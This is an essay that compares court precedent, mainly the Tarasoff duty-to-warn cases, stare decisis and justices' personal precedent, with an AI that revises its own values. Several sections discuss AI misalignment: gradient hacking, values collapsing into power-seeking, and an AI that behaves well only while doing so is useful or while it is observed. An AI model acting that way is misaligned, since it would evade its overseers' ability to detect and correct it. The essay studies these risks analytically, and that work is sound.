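# Courts and precedent as a model for an AI that revises its own values

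## What is a system of precedent, and why compare it with an AI that revises its own values?

A precedent is a past court decision that counts as a reason to decide later similar cases the same way. Lawyers call the practice of following precedent *stare decisis*, after a Latin phrase about standing by past decisions. In England, the United States and other common-law countries, much of the law on contracts, property and accidental injury grew out of such decisions without an overall plan. Judges settled one dispute at a time and gave reasons, and later judges extended some of those reasons and narrowed others.

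An AI system that can reason about its own values may also change them. People who study the long-run behaviour of AI have long worried that such changes would lead it to pursue a single simple goal without limit. Courts have reasoned about and revised norms for centuries, and have ended up with a dense body of particular rules and exceptions. That looks encouraging, but how much so depends on what courts have and an AI may lack: many judges, opposing parties who bring the hard cases, legislatures that can overrule the courts, and a public that accepts or rejects their authority.

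### Holdings, and ways around them

Later courts must follow only one part of a court's written opinion, the holding. The other remarks are dicta, which a later court may find persuasive or may ignore. The two can be hard to tell apart. *The Adjudicative Model of Precedent* (Tyler, 2020) illustrates this with an old classroom example, a statute that bans vehicles from a park. A court clears a woman who rode her tricycle there, on the ground that human-powered objects are not vehicles. The next defendant rode a bicycle. If the holding is only that the facts of the first case lead to its outcome, the second court can convict the cyclist, as long as its rationale would also have cleared the tricycle rider (for example, that tricycles are slower and the legislature was worried about speed). If the holding is the first court's stated reason, the second court must also clear the cyclist.

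Most American courts treat a statement as a holding only when the outcome required it, and Tyler finds that the US Supreme Court has read that requirement in four different ways. A few jurisdictions, including the federal Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, count any ruling that expressly resolves an issue in the case. Tyler compared the Ninth Circuit's decisions before and after it adopted this broader definition and found that its judges became more likely to follow their own precedent in disputes over what was holding and what was dictum. The drawback he sees is that judges who can make any such ruling binding have a motive to decide issues they could have left alone.

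Stare decisis is vertical when a lower court follows a higher one. A trial judge in Oakland must apply the California Supreme Court's holdings whether or not she agrees with them. It is horizontal when a court follows its own past decisions. At the top of the system, no higher court can enforce this habit.

A court can distinguish a precedent, which means declining to apply it because the new case differs in a relevant way, as the court that convicts the cyclist does with the tricycle case. A court can also overrule a precedent, usually its own, which means rejecting it outright. The US Supreme Court did this in 2019 to two precedents that were decades old. Less openly, a court can replace a precedent's reasoning and keep its result. In 1935 the Supreme Court upheld limits on the president's power to dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission, reasoning that their duties were not purely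 executive. In 1988 it upheld similar limits for a prosecutor whose duties were plainly executive. It replaced the 1935 reasoning but still treated the case as good law, because the new reasoning would have led to the same result. Where a constitution does not fix the answer, the legislature can also pass a statute that changes the law a court has laid down, which is called a legislative override.

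### One killing, two opinions

A dispute over when a therapist must break a patient's confidence shows most of these moves. On 27 October 1969 Prosenjit Poddar killed Tatiana Tarasoff in Berkeley, California. According to her parents' complaint, he had told Lawrence Moore, his psychologist at the university's hospital, two months earlier that he planned to kill a young woman when she came home from a summer in Brazil. He did not name her, but she was easy to identify. Moore wrote to the campus police to ask for help confining Poddar. Officers detained Poddar, decided he was rational, and released him after he promised to stay away from her. The director of psychiatry then asked the police to return Moore's letter, and ordered his staff to destroy the therapy notes and take no further steps to confine Poddar. Nobody warned Tatiana or her family.

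Her parents sued the therapists, the police and the university. The trial court threw the case out and the court of appeal agreed. In December 1974 the California Supreme Court reversed, by five votes to two according to *Time*. It held in *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1974) that a therapist who determines, or should determine, that a warning is essential to avert danger from a patient must give one. The police could be liable as well, on the theory that the "bungled" attempt to confine Poddar had put him off further therapy and so made things worse.

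Daley (1975), in *Tarasoff and the Psychotherapist's Duty to Warn*, wrote that psychiatrists saw the 1974 opinion as a threat to the very basis of their work. The American Psychiatric Association and seven other bodies, including associations of psychologists, social workers and hospitals, asked for a rehearing as *amici curiae* ("friends of the court"), outsiders who file a brief because a ruling will affect them. The court agreed, which *Warning Third Parties* (Rosenhan, Teitelbaum and colleagues, 1993) calls atypical, and in July 1976 it vacated its own opinion and issued another. Vacating is different from overruling. The court withdrew its answer while the dispute was still open, so the 1974 opinion never became a precedent that later courts had to follow.

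Justice Tobriner wrote both opinions. In the California Supreme Court's *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976), he began with an old common-law rule that nobody has a duty to control another person's conduct or to warn the people it endangers. Courts had made exceptions where the defendant had a special relationship with the dangerous person or the victim. In the earlier California cases the defendant had a relationship with both, but Tobriner saw no logic in that limit. He pointed out that courts in other states had held doctors liable to people whom their patients infected, when the doctor missed a contagious disease or failed to warn the family. He also cited a federal case in which the Veterans Administration placed a mental patient on a farm without telling the farmer about the man's background, and the patient borrowed a car, drove to his wife's home and killed her.

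From these he drew the new holding. Once a therapist determines, or by the standards of the profession should have determined, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to someone else, the therapist must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the case, that could mean warning the victim, telling the police, or taking other steps. *Untangling Tarasoff* (Seligman 1977) described the change as a move to a more flexible duty. The court also found the police not liable, since they had no special relationship to Poddar or to Tatiana. Tobriner acknowledged that legal duties "are not discoverable facts of nature" but express a judgment that someone should be liable in cases of a certain type.

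The opinion also shows how hard it can be to identify a holding. Tobriner remarked that the court would hesitate to excuse a therapist who kept quiet about a patient's plan to assassinate the President, but this is a dictum because no such patient was before the court. The words "should have determined" are harder to classify. Poddar's therapists had predicted the violence, so the outcome did not require a rule for therapists who fail to predict it, and a strict reader could call that half of the rule a dictum too. Yet in 1990 a federal court in Kansas, in *Mahomes-Vinson v. United States*, read the California holding as covering more than therapists who knew of the danger.

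Three of the seven justices refused to join the opinion. The year before, in *People v. Burnick*, the same court had found psychiatric predictions of danger so unreliable that it required proof beyond reasonable doubt before the state could commit anyone as a mentally disordered sex offender. The psychiatric associations based their argument on that unreliability. Tobriner distinguished *Burnick* because it concerned locking a person up, and a warning burdens the patient far less. Justice Mosk agreed that this particular suit could go forward but doubted the distinction, because both cases turned on whether psychiatrists can tell who is dangerous. He wrote that the majority's wider rule led into "the wonderland of clairvoyance", and he would have imposed a duty only on a therapist who actually predicts violence.

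Justice Clark, joined by Justice McComb, would have imposed no duty. He argued that the legislature had already weighed the interests and could investigate and debate them better than a court could. California's statute on the commitment and treatment of the mentally ill, the Lanterman-Petris-Short Act, made patient information confidential, with narrow exceptions that did not fit Poddar's case. The majority replied that the act did not cover the treatment Poddar received, which left the question to the common law. Clark also argued that the duty would increase violence overall, because patients who feared disclosure would stay away or hold back, and therapists who feared lawsuits would warn and commit too many people. He cited a study of 989 people whom psychiatrists had judged too dangerous for ordinary mental hospitals. After a Supreme Court decision forced their transfer to such hospitals,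 only seven did or threatened anything dangerous enough within a year to be sent back. The majority found the forecast of harm to therapy speculative, and noted that a similar forecast in an earlier case had not come true.

Over the next decade, courts worked out how far the duty extended. In 1978 a California appeal court declined to apply it to a therapist who had not warned the parents of a suicidal patient. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county had released a young offender who had made general threats and who then killed a child in the neighbourhood. The majority of the state supreme court distinguished *Tarasoff*, reasoning that one call could have warned Tatiana, whereas the county would have had to warn the public at large, which would have done little good and harmed its rehabilitation programme. Tobriner dissented. In 1983 courts widened the duty. The state supreme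 court allowed a claim on behalf of a child who had been present when a patient shot his mother, and a federal appeals court held a psychiatrist at fault for not obtaining old records from which he could have inferred the danger, though the patient had threatened nobody in particular.

By then therapists wanted a clearer rule. According to San Mateo County Health's *Mental Health Policy 93-08*, the legislature enacted section 43.92 of the Civil Code in 1985; Rosenhan and colleagues say it took effect on 1 January 1986 and describe it as a response to requests from mental-health professionals. A therapist is liable for failing to warn or protect only if the patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a readily identifiable victim, and the therapist meets the duty by making reasonable efforts to tell the victim and the police. Rosenhan and colleagues think the section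 appears to undo the federal ruling about old records. It is also close to what Mosk wanted in 1976, since therapists are no longer liable for failing to foresee violence. The California Legislature's *SB 1134 (Yee)* (2012) proposed to drop the word "warn" and leave a duty to protect, and the California Civil Code's *Section 43.92* (2022) now has that wording. The American Psychiatric Association's *APA Signs Onto Amicus Brief Supporting Confidentiality* (2016) reports a new brief to the California Supreme Court against extending the duty from an identifiable person to large parts of the public.

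The decision was not binding outside California. A New Jersey court followed it in 1979, and Washington's supreme court did so in 1983. In *Nasser v. Parker* (1995), the Virginia Supreme Court held that an ordinary doctor-patient relationship is not enough to create the duty. In *Thapar v. Zezulka* (1999), the Texas Supreme Court declined to adopt a duty to warn, pointing to a state statute that allowed therapists to disclose threats but did not require it. States therefore answer the same question differently, and each can see how the others' rules work in practice.

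A rule does not always improve in practice when a court refines it. A 1984 study by Daniel Givelber and colleagues in the *Wisconsin Law Review*, which Rosenhan and colleagues quote, found that therapists' attitudes, knowledge and behaviour followed the court's blunter 1974 rule, protect by warning, far more than the 1976 rule that replaced it.

### The same confidence, told to a machine

Suppose the listener is an AI system that offers emotional support and has some way to alert a person. A user tells it that he is going to kill a woman when she comes back from abroad, and the details he has let slip over several weeks are enough to identify her. The system faces the question Moore faced. It could answer partly as a court would, by recalling earlier conversations in which it kept or broke a confidence, asking which of them this one resembles, deciding, and recording the reason for next time.

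Much of what happened in California has no obvious counterpart for an AI. Tatiana's parents sued because they had lost their daughter and could find out why. If an AI fails to warn a woman, she and her family may never learn that the conversation took place. If the AI's first rule is as blunt as the 1974 rule, no professional associations will write in to object, as eight did in California, and no fellow judge like Mosk or Clark will record the objection. The legislature can still act, but only on problems it hears about.

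The problem Clark identified would also be worse with an AI. He observed that very many patients voice threats and very few carry them out, so a rule that makes therapists even slightly more likely to warn produces many needless warnings. Thousands of therapists would shift by different amounts, but copies of one AI system, talking with a very large number of people, would all shift by the same amount. An AI could therefore copy the judges' reasoning exactly and still miss the corrections that reshaped the rule between 1974 and 1986, though this doesn't settle whether the AI should warn.

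### How reflection could change an AI's values

The AI above only applies its values and keeps notes. A self-refining AI also reasons about its values in a way that changes the values it or its successors act on. The AI's own conclusions must contribute to the change, so ordinary training does not count, because the developers choose what to reward. Those conclusions could contribute in several ways.

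Training is one way an AI could revise its own values. Developers train a neural network by gradient descent, which makes many small adjustments to the network's numerical weights to raise its score. In *Value systematization* (2023), the AI researcher Richard Ngo describes how this procedure might "distil" into the weights a model's own thoughts about how to trade off goals in an unfamiliar situation. A model could also work out which new values would best tidy up its present ones, and reason with the aim of having training build the conclusion into its weights. Ngo counts this as gradient hacking, in which a model steers its own training.

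A simpler route is for a system that keeps a memory between sessions to write down how it resolved a conflict and consult the note next time. This changes its conduct without changing its weights. It is the nearest thing to a law report, since people can read the notes and delete them. Or the system may work from a written statement of principles and be able to propose or make amendments, which is closer to legislating. Lastly, an AI that helps to build the next model, by selecting that model's training examples or grading its answers, can pass on its conclusions without altering itself.

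These routes differ a good deal in how much an overseer can see. An overseer can read a changed sentence in a list of principles, but a changed disposition in the weights may show up only in conduct, and perhaps only in the rare situations where it matters. One commenter on Ngo's essay thought his account fitted the results of training better than it fitted reflection. Ngo answered that people's values do seem to change under reflection much as he describes, and asked why an AI's should not. The reply was that a system that suddenly gained the means to edit itself might change in idiosyncratic ways, without human-like guardrails.

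### Simplicity against conservatism

Ngo worries about a change he calls value systematization, in which an agent comes to represent its previous values as examples or special cases of simpler, broader values. He models this on scientific progress. General relativity took in Newton's mechanics as a special case, and evolutionary theory did the same for many separate facts about animal behaviour. The need to fit the data limits how far a scientist can simplify a theory. Values have no data of that kind to fit, so the limit comes from what Ngo calls conservatism, the wish to preserve the values and goals one already has.

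Ngo's clearest human example is utilitarianism. Utilitarians start from much the same moral intuitions as everyone else and come to care mainly about maximising welfare, which covers many of those intuitions and gives definite answers where they conflict. But some of their old values no longer matter in themselves. A person who prized honesty for its own sake may conclude that it matters only for its effects, and start to lie when lying is useful. Ngo thinks that people who make this move care far more about simplicity than about conservatism. He also notes that people systematize their morals but hardly ever their taste in food, so they may be a poor guide to what AIs will do.

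In an AI, the process could start from values that look harmless together. Ngo expects that early in training, systems will pick up values tied to whatever earned high reward, including obedience, honesty, curiosity, access to more tools, emotional connection with users, and appearing trustworthy. A system might then reinterpret its liking for emotional connection and for seeming trustworthy as a liking for influence over people. Curiosity and the gathering of tools and resources might become a drive for power over the world. Some systematizations could turn out well, and Ngo lists benevolence towards other agents as a possible result.

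A simple, broad goal worries people for two reasons that reinforce each other. First, a broad goal has no natural stopping point, so almost any resource or any weakening of human control would serve it. Having many narrow values discourages extreme acts. Seizing power, for example, conflicts with honesty, obedience and kindness. If one goal ranks above those values, the AI treats these conflicts only as drawbacks to weigh against that goal. Second, an AI whose values have shifted in this way may go on behaving well because good behaviour is now useful to it, and an observer would see no difference until the AI had a chance to do better for itself by behaving badly.

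Ngo does not think the most extreme outcome is likely. The standard example, which he takes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, is a machine that fills the universe with some trivial molecular shape. Earlier versions of the machine would find that goal alien, and they would resist the change if they were anywhere near as conservative as people are. He expects early human-level systems to be more conservative than people, because they have more room to store complicated values and less need to compress them. The simplest goal also need not be microscopic, because a capable mind has concepts at many scales, and "maximise power" or "maximise human flourishing" may be about as simple to it as any molecule. Ngo agrees that the whole account is speculative.

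A sceptic commenting on the essay asked why an agent that values X, Y and Z would replace them with W, a neat summary of them, when it could use W as a shortcut and go on caring about X, Y and Z. Ngo answered that the old values are often not well defined. Someone who holds two conflicting rules has no procedure for resolving the conflict, and systematizing supplies one. Another commenter suggested that the agent could instead add a special case, so that one rule beats the other in that kind of situation, and let each such decision adjust what the two rules mean.

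That proposal roughly describes precedent. In *Tarasoff*, the confidentiality of therapy conflicted with the protection of life, and the court ranked the two rules for one type of situation and left both standing. Tobriner could have taken a more systematic approach. He acknowledged a general principle that a person owes care to everyone his conduct foreseeably endangers, and he could have abolished the old rule against duties to control others. Instead, he wrote that the court need not decide whether foreseeability alone would be enough. In a footnote, he observed that courts usually call the old rule morally questionable but leave it in place and add to the list of special relationships that count as exceptions. Clark's second argument took the systematic approach, judging the duty by its effect on the total amount of violence, which made the case depend on a forecast that neither side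 could supply. But a long list of exceptions is hard to learn, and between 1976 and 1985 California's therapists could not easily tell whom they had to protect.

### Three claims and a test

People can draw three different conclusions from this likeness. The prediction claim is that a reflecting AI's values would not collapse into one simple goal, because case-based law did not. The design claim is that developers should make an AI's values change the way courts refine law. The authority claim is that values refined in this way deserve the deference that court decisions get.

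Of the three claims, only the design claim has recognisable advocates. The legal scholar Nicholas Caputo, who compares judges with AI models, does related work. The prediction claim is a reconstruction based on the worry about systematization and the record of the courts. Ngo's doubts about extreme goals rest on conservatism and on how minds store concepts, and he doesn't appeal to judges. The authority claim is also a reconstruction, of what someone would have to believe to let an AI act on its refined values over the objections of the people affected.

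All three argue by analogy, and philosophers have worked out when such arguments are good. Mary Hesse, in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963), distinguished the similarities between two things from the causal relations within each. Sharing many properties proves little unless, in the familiar thing, those properties help cause the further property one hopes to find in the unfamiliar thing. The two things also must not differ in any respect essential to that cause. Paul Bartha, in *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010), asks for a clear connection in the known case between the shared features and the conclusion, and a reason to think the same connection could hold in the new case. A likeness between courts and an AI therefore supports a conclusion only if what produced the result in courts is also present in the AI.

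Tobriner's use of the infection cases, which was also an argument from likeness, shows how the test works. Doctors had a duty to a patient's family because treating the patient gave them knowledge of a danger to others and an easy way to avert it. A therapist with a violent patient seems to be in the same position. Clark objected that nobody could reliably find out who would become violent, while the standard of care for doctors assumes that a competent member of the profession can find out the relevant facts. If he was right, the feature that made the duty reasonable for infections was missing for violence, however alike the two relationships looked.

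The authority claim depends on what justifies deference to a court, and cleverness is a small part of that. The Tarasoffs and the therapists could both appear and argue, and therapists who disliked the outcome could go to the legislature, and did. The design claim depends on what made the law improve. The court changed the duty to warn into a duty of reasonable care after outsiders had objected, so a developer who copies the case-by-case reasoning but leaves out the objectors has copied only part of what produced the improvement.

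The prediction claim depends on why court-made law stayed moderate, assuming it did. *Thompson*, a Californian case from 1980, complicates the answer. When the court narrowed the duty, Tobriner dissented. He returned to the general principle that a defendant owes care to everyone his conduct foreseeably endangers, and argued that a readily identifiable victim was not essential. He had the same training as his colleagues and the same precedents, one of which he had written, yet he arrived at the simpler and broader rule. That rule did not become California law in 1980 because his colleagues outvoted him.

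## Can a single agent be bound by its own past decisions?

If Tobriner had been California's only judge, his broader rule would have become law, but he could also have dropped it at any time, and nobody would have had the authority to stop him. An AI that keeps a record of its decisions and consults it in similar cases is in roughly that position, and some philosophers have argued that nothing binds such an agent.

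### The power to release

Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651), while asking whether a sovereign must obey the laws he makes, that "he that is bound to himself only, is not bound." He reasoned that whoever imposes an obligation can also lift it. Someone who has an obligation only to himself is the one who imposed it, so he can lift it whenever he likes. Hobbes thought that a person who can be free whenever he likes is already free.

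If this is right, horizontal stare decisis doesn't really bind any court with nobody above it. Part of the answer for courts is that no single justice can release the others. But the last premise is also doubtful. Members of a parliament can repeal a tax, but they owe it until they do. Repeal is a separate public act that takes time, so the rule still applies in the meantime to the people who have the power to abolish it. A private resolution has no such period, because deciding that it no longer counts and acting as if it doesn't happen at nearly the same moment.

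Hobbes's conclusion therefore fits some AI designs better than others. If a system may set aside an earlier decision whenever a new argument seems better to it, its past decisions are only advice. If it can depart from a decision only by recording a proposed change with reasons and then waiting before acting on it, it can still free itself, but not at will. Something has to enforce the wait, though. If the AI can delete the waiting period as easily as it could have ignored the decision, Hobbes's argument applies to the waiting period too.

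### Following a rule and seeming to follow it

Another argument is that an agent that wants to follow its past decisions may be unable to tell whether it is doing so. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined a man who writes "S" in his diary whenever he has a certain sensation. The man cannot explain "S" to anyone else, so he has to rely on his memory of which sensation it stands for, and he has nothing to check that memory against. Whatever seems right to him will be right, so Wittgenstein concluded that it makes no sense to talk about "right" here. He compared using one untestable memory to confirm another to buying several copies of the same morning paper to make sure that its story was true.

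Wittgenstein argued that following a rule must differ from thinking that one is following it, because people can be wrong about this. The difference requires some check besides the rule-follower's own impression, and a person with only his own impressions has none. Readers disagree about whether Wittgenstein meant this to cover anyone who lives alone, or only rules that nobody else could check even in principle. A written record satisfies the narrower requirement, because people can read an AI's notes and see what it decided.

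The notes still need interpreting, however. Saul Kripke drew a more radical problem from Wittgenstein in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose someone who has only added numbers below 57 works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic tells her that the answer should be 5, because by "plus" she has always meant "quus", an operation that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. All her past answers fit both operations. Any instruction she gave herself also needs interpreting, so it cannot settle which one she meant. Kripke concluded that no fact about the person in isolation shows which rule she was following. On his reading of Wittgenstein, people can speak of correct and incorrect answers because a community compares its members' answers with its own.

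The judge who cleared the human-powered tricycle could face the same difficulty. The next rider's tricycle has a small electric motor that assists pedalling. The first opinion is consistent both with a rule that "human-powered" means having no motor and with a rule that pedalling must supply most of the power. If there is only one judge, she will treat whichever reading seems natural to her as what the first opinion meant all along.

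Simon Blackburn replied to Kripke in *The Individual Strikes Back* (1984) that a community is no better off than an individual. A million people's past answers cannot show that they meant plus rather than quus any more than one person's can, since all of them might have meant quus. If the members of a community can correct one another, a person can correct their earlier self in much the same way. For example, a castaway who notches a stick for each day can notice that he cut two notches on Tuesday.

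Blackburn's reply seems to succeed against the claim that a solitary agent cannot follow a rule. It does less to answer the practical worry that the later self shares the earlier self's blind spots and has an interest in the outcome. Kant, who pictured conscience as an inner court, thought the accused had to imagine someone else as the judge. Developers don't have to imagine one, because they can keep an earlier version of an AI system and ask it about the electric tricycle. A court cannot question a dead judge this way. The earlier version may be mistaken too, and Kripke pointed out that how someone would answer is not always how she should answer. But its reply is a real check because the current version doesn't control it.

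### Justices who follow themselves

Judges treat their own past views as reasons. Re (2023), in *Personal Precedent at the Supreme Court*, calls a judge's presumptive adherence to her own earlier stated views personal precedent. According to a summary from the University of Virginia, where Re taught law, justices try not to disavow what they wrote in dissents, as appeals-court judges or as academics, or what they told senators at their confirmation hearings, because they don't want to look hypocritical or opportunistic. Re thinks the practice is largely inevitable and often beneficial, but that justices should create fewer personal precedents. He also argues that it both supports and limits the Court's institutional precedent, and cites *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), in which the Court overruled its abortion precedents *Roe v. Wade* and *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*.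 One member of the majority, Clarence Thomas, had already voted to overrule *Roe* thirty years earlier. An institution's precedent depends on its members' willingness to follow it, and some of them may have committed themselves against it long ago.

In *Supreme Court Norms of Impersonality*, Larsen worries about "self stare decisis", the habit of justices who lost a case repeating their dissent each time the issue returns, usually without asking whether the precedent meets the normal conditions for overruling. Justices Brennan and Marshall repeated more than 2,100 times that the death penalty was unconstitutional. The custom is fairly new, since as late as the 1930s it was not unusual for justices to keep their disagreement to themselves. Larsen prefers the practice of the second Justice Harlan, who had criticised *Miranda* and *Mapp v. Ohio*, two decisions that protected criminal suspects,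 but routinely joined later opinions that applied them. He set his own view aside until a majority was ready to reconsider.

In a 1996 article, the political scientists Jeffrey Segal and Harold Spaeth tried to count how often justices do what Harlan did. A justice who agreed with a precedent when the Court set it will probably vote for it later anyway, so those votes cannot show whether precedent has any force. Segal and Spaeth therefore looked only at justices who had dissented from a landmark decision, and checked how they voted when the issue came back. Of 346 such votes, 9.2 per cent followed the precedent. Feldman reports in *Empirical SCOTUS* that none of the fifteen justices they studied followed precedent over an earlier dissent more than a third of the time. *Majority Rule or Minority Will* (Spaeth and Segal, 1999) extended the study to the Court's whole history and found that precedent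 had a slight effect in the least prominent cases. The overall figure was 12 per cent.

Other political scientists think that counting votes is the wrong way to detect the influence of precedent. Knight and Epstein (1996), in *The Norm of Stare Decisis*, describe precedent as a norm that justices work around. A justice who wants a certain rule settles for the nearest one that the norm allows, and a count of who won would miss that compromise. They counted how often lawyers cited precedent in their briefs, how often justices appealed to it in their private conferences and opinions, and how often the Court altered it, and they found the pattern that such a norm would produce. This is good evidence that precedent shapes how justices argue, but weaker evidence that it changes what they decide, because people also cite authorities for conclusions they reached on other grounds.

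Bartels (2009), in *The Constraining Capacity of Legal Doctrine on the U.S. Supreme Court*, found that some legal rules constrain the justices more than others. In free-speech cases, the Court applies strict scrutiny to laws that restrict speech because of its content, striking them down unless the government shows a compelling reason and a narrowly drawn law. Ideology had much less influence on the justices' votes under strict scrutiny than under the other two tests. It strongly influenced their votes under the intermediate test, which presumes no outcome, and under the most lenient test, which presumes that the law is valid. A presumption was therefore not enough to constrain the justices.

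Segal and Spaeth found that about nine votes in ten matched the justice's own earlier position, but by their own standard this shows only that justices rarely change their minds. They count a precedent as an influence only if it leads a justice to a result she would not otherwise have reached. Evidence of personal precedent would therefore be a justice who voted in line with her old dissent after coming to disagree with it, and from outside, her vote would look like ordinary conviction. In the clearest single case of self-restraint, a justice voted against his own earlier position. Chief Justice Roberts voted in *June Medical Services v. Russo* (2020) to follow an abortion precedent from which he had dissented, and wrote that he still thought it wrong. But he does not defer to precedent consistently. Feldman found that he had voted to overturn precedent in more than 77 per cent of the cases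 since 2005 in which the Court did so.

Better evidence comes from what justices write. Larsen notes that they cite their own separate opinions as authority, explain at length how a new vote fits with their old ones, and accuse colleagues of inconsistency. She suspects that some of this anxiety comes from criticism by academics and others who watch the Court. If so, that anxiety is a poor guide to what a lone agent would do, because the justices publish every opinion and their rivals can quote them, while few people may ever read an AI's file of decisions. Larsen also offers a more hopeful comparison, to a dog that stays put in the park because it is used to the leash, even when nobody is holding the other end. Training might give an AI a similar habit, which Hobbes's argument doesn't address.

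Personal and institutional precedent are the same thing for one AI with one file, but they differ once a new model inherits the file. Justices write "we" when they describe opinions that the Court issued before they were born. A successor model could likewise treat its predecessor's decisions as its own, or it could follow only those it would have reached itself, in which case inheriting them would make no difference. Harlan's practice is a sensible middle course for a model that disagrees with an inherited decision. The model would apply the decision, record its disagreement, and wait until someone has agreed to reconsider it.

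### How one choice becomes a precedent for the next

None of this explains why a person's past choices should have any pull when nobody is watching. The psychiatrist George Ainslie developed an explanation that starts from the way people and animals value delayed rewards. Ainslie and Monterosso, in *Will as Intertemporal Bargaining*, use a formula from the psychologist James Mazur:

value = amount / (1 + k × delay)

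Suppose a person values a delayed reward at its amount divided by 1 + kD, where D is the delay in days and k measures impatience. If k is 1 per day, she prefers 60 now to 100 tomorrow, because the 100 is worth only 100 / 2 = 50 to her today. If both rewards are ten days further off, they are worth 60 / 11, about 5.5, and 100 / 12, about 8.3, so she prefers to wait for the 100. She can therefore sincerely plan on Monday to resist a temptation on Friday, then give in on Friday without having miscalculated. People show this reversal with food, money and relief from noise. Some pigeons will even peck a key in advance that removes a small, tempting reward from their later options.

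Now suppose the same choice comes up every week and she decides for all the weeks together. With this curve, the value of distant rewards falls slowly, so the later weeks add more to the patient option than to the impatient one.

| Weekly choices taken together | Always take 60 at once | Always wait a day for 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0 | 50.0 |
| 6 | 78.0 | 77.7 |
| 7 | 79.4 | 80.0 |
| 10 | 82.5 | 85.2 |

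By the seventh week the order has flipped, although today's rewards haven't changed. Ainslie and Monterosso describe an experiment in which Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello found the same effect in college students. The students were more willing to wait for larger amounts of money or food when they made one choice for all five weeks than when they chose each week separately. Ainslie and Monterosso also found the effect in all eight rats they tested with sugar water.

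Outside a laboratory, a person cannot make ten weeks of choices at once, but she can notice that what she does today is the best available predictor of what she will do next week. If she smokes this cigarette, she has reason to expect that she will smoke the later ones, so the whole series is at stake in this one choice. Ainslie and Monterosso describe her successive selves as players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting once and all lose if everyone defects. Later selves cannot punish an earlier one, and the only threat is that they will treat its lapse as a precedent and give up too.

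Their thought experiment about a smoker isolates the role of precedent. An angel tells someone who is trying to quit that she will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow, whatever she does now. Refusing today's cigarette then seems pointless. If the angel instead tells her that she will never smoke again after today, the cigarette seems harmless. Abstaining is worth the effort only while her future conduct is uncertain and today's choice can affect what she expects of herself. Kirby and Guastello also found some support for this. Students became more patient when it was suggested to them that a current choice might predict later ones, though less so than when the choices were actually linked.

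The best reply to Hobbes from the psychology is that the smoker can release herself from her rule at any moment, but each time she does, she loses some confidence that she will ever stop.

*Willpower and Personal Rules* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2004) shows that the mechanism also needs imperfect memory. People treat a past lapse as evidence about their willpower because they no longer remember exactly what moved them at the time. Someone who remembered her motives perfectly would learn nothing new about herself from her conduct. An AI that stored the actual reasoning behind each decision would be close to that condition, whereas one that began each session with a few short notes would have to infer its character from its record, as people do.

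A critic of Ainslie's work, writing in 2005, accepts that the force of a commitment depends partly on what present action predicts about later action, but is not convinced that the will is a contest among rival selves or interests. On this view, self-prediction is enough to explain commitment, without any bargaining. This simpler theory would apply more easily to an AI, since one need not find competing parties inside it. But a prediction matters only if the later self might do something the present self would regret, and the bargaining theory at least explains why it might.

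### Why an AI with stable preferences might bother

The danger may be absent in an AI that discounts exponentially, as financial markets do. Under exponential discounting, a reward loses the same fraction of its remaining value with each day of delay. If that fraction is half, 60 now beats 100 tomorrow by 60 to 50. Taking any number of weekly choices together multiplies both values by the same number, so the 60 still wins by the same ratio. The agent also never changes its ranking of two rewards merely because one has come near. Ainslie and Monterosso conclude that such an agent would have no reason to make personal rules or to evaluate its decisions as precedents. It could make a plan and expect to carry it out, and if circumstances changed, it would revise the plan in a way its earlier self had no reason to prevent.

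A self-refining AI differs from this agent, even if it discounts exponentially, because the chain of cooperation depends on later selves who want the same things, and the AI's later versions may have different values. The earlier version then has a reason to bind the later one. The later one has a reason to comply only if it cares how its own successors will treat its decisions and expects them to follow its example. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, but caused by changing values instead of impatience. The arrangement is fragile because a version that can write its values directly into its successor does not need the successor's cooperation.

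Other motives for following past decisions don't depend on any conflict between selves. One is that present reasoning may be mistaken. An argument for abandoning an old value can seem compelling and contain an error, and an AI that has decided twenty similar cases the other way has some evidence against the argument. That evidence is weaker than it looks if one fixed bias produced all twenty decisions. It also no longer gives the AI enough reason to follow them once it feels sure enough that they were wrong, whereas Roberts followed a precedent that he was sure was wrong. To do the same, an AI would have to distrust its own feeling of certainty, which seems reasonable for the kind of argument Ngo worries about, in which a tidy new principle replaces many old values.

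People will also try to talk an AI system into exceptions. A man tells the emotional-support system that he is a police officer and needs to know what his wife has confided to it. If the system judges every request afresh, he can come back with a new story each day until one works. If its earlier refusals count as precedents, he has to show how his new request differs from the ones it refused. Bénabou and Tirole find a similar pattern in people, who are more likely to hold rigidly to a rule when it is hard to check whether an excuse is genuine. But a manipulator who succeeds once can cite that decision as a precedent too.

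An AI that runs as many copies has a further reason to follow its past decisions. On the same day, thousands of copies may each hear someone confess to planning a killing, each after a different conversation, and a shared file of decisions would help them treat similar cases alike. This resembles courts following one another more than one agent binding itself. It works only if the copies follow the decisions they read, which researchers have begun to test.

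The strongest motive for an AI to keep to its past decisions is that other people plan around what it will do. A patient deciding whether to confide in a therapist needs to know beforehand when the therapist would warn someone. In a 2019 dissent that Feldman quotes, Justice Kagan gave predictability and people's reliance on past decisions among her reasons for following precedent, and wrote that reversing a decision takes more than a belief that it was wrong. But an agent that keeps to its decisions because other people rely on them is bound to those people as well as to itself, and Hobbes would agree that it cannot release itself from what it owes them. The motive also disappears wherever nobody can see what the AI does, so an AI with no other reason to be consistent would be consistent only when observed.

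### Countable rules

Ainslie and Monterosso warn that when an agent does manage to bind itself, the result can be worse than the impulses it replaced. A personal rule enforces itself only if the person can tell clearly whether she has kept it, so people come to favour rules about things they can easily count, such as money, over things they can't, such as the value of a good night's sleep. Someone whose rule is to maximise her money becomes a miser, and someone whose rule is to minimise risk becomes obsessively careful. Even a bold financier does worse if he insists on maximising each year's profit. In a 1997 study that Bénabou and Tirole discuss and another economist has disputed, Camerer and colleagues found that many New York taxi drivers stopped work when they reached a daily earnings target, so they worked longest on the days when customers were scarcest.

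People have hoped that reasoning from precedent would keep an AI's values numerous and particular. In an individual it can do the opposite, because the precedents that survive are the ones that are easy to check. A person who follows them strictly can end up with something close to a single, simple goal, as a miser can through a series of careful decisions.

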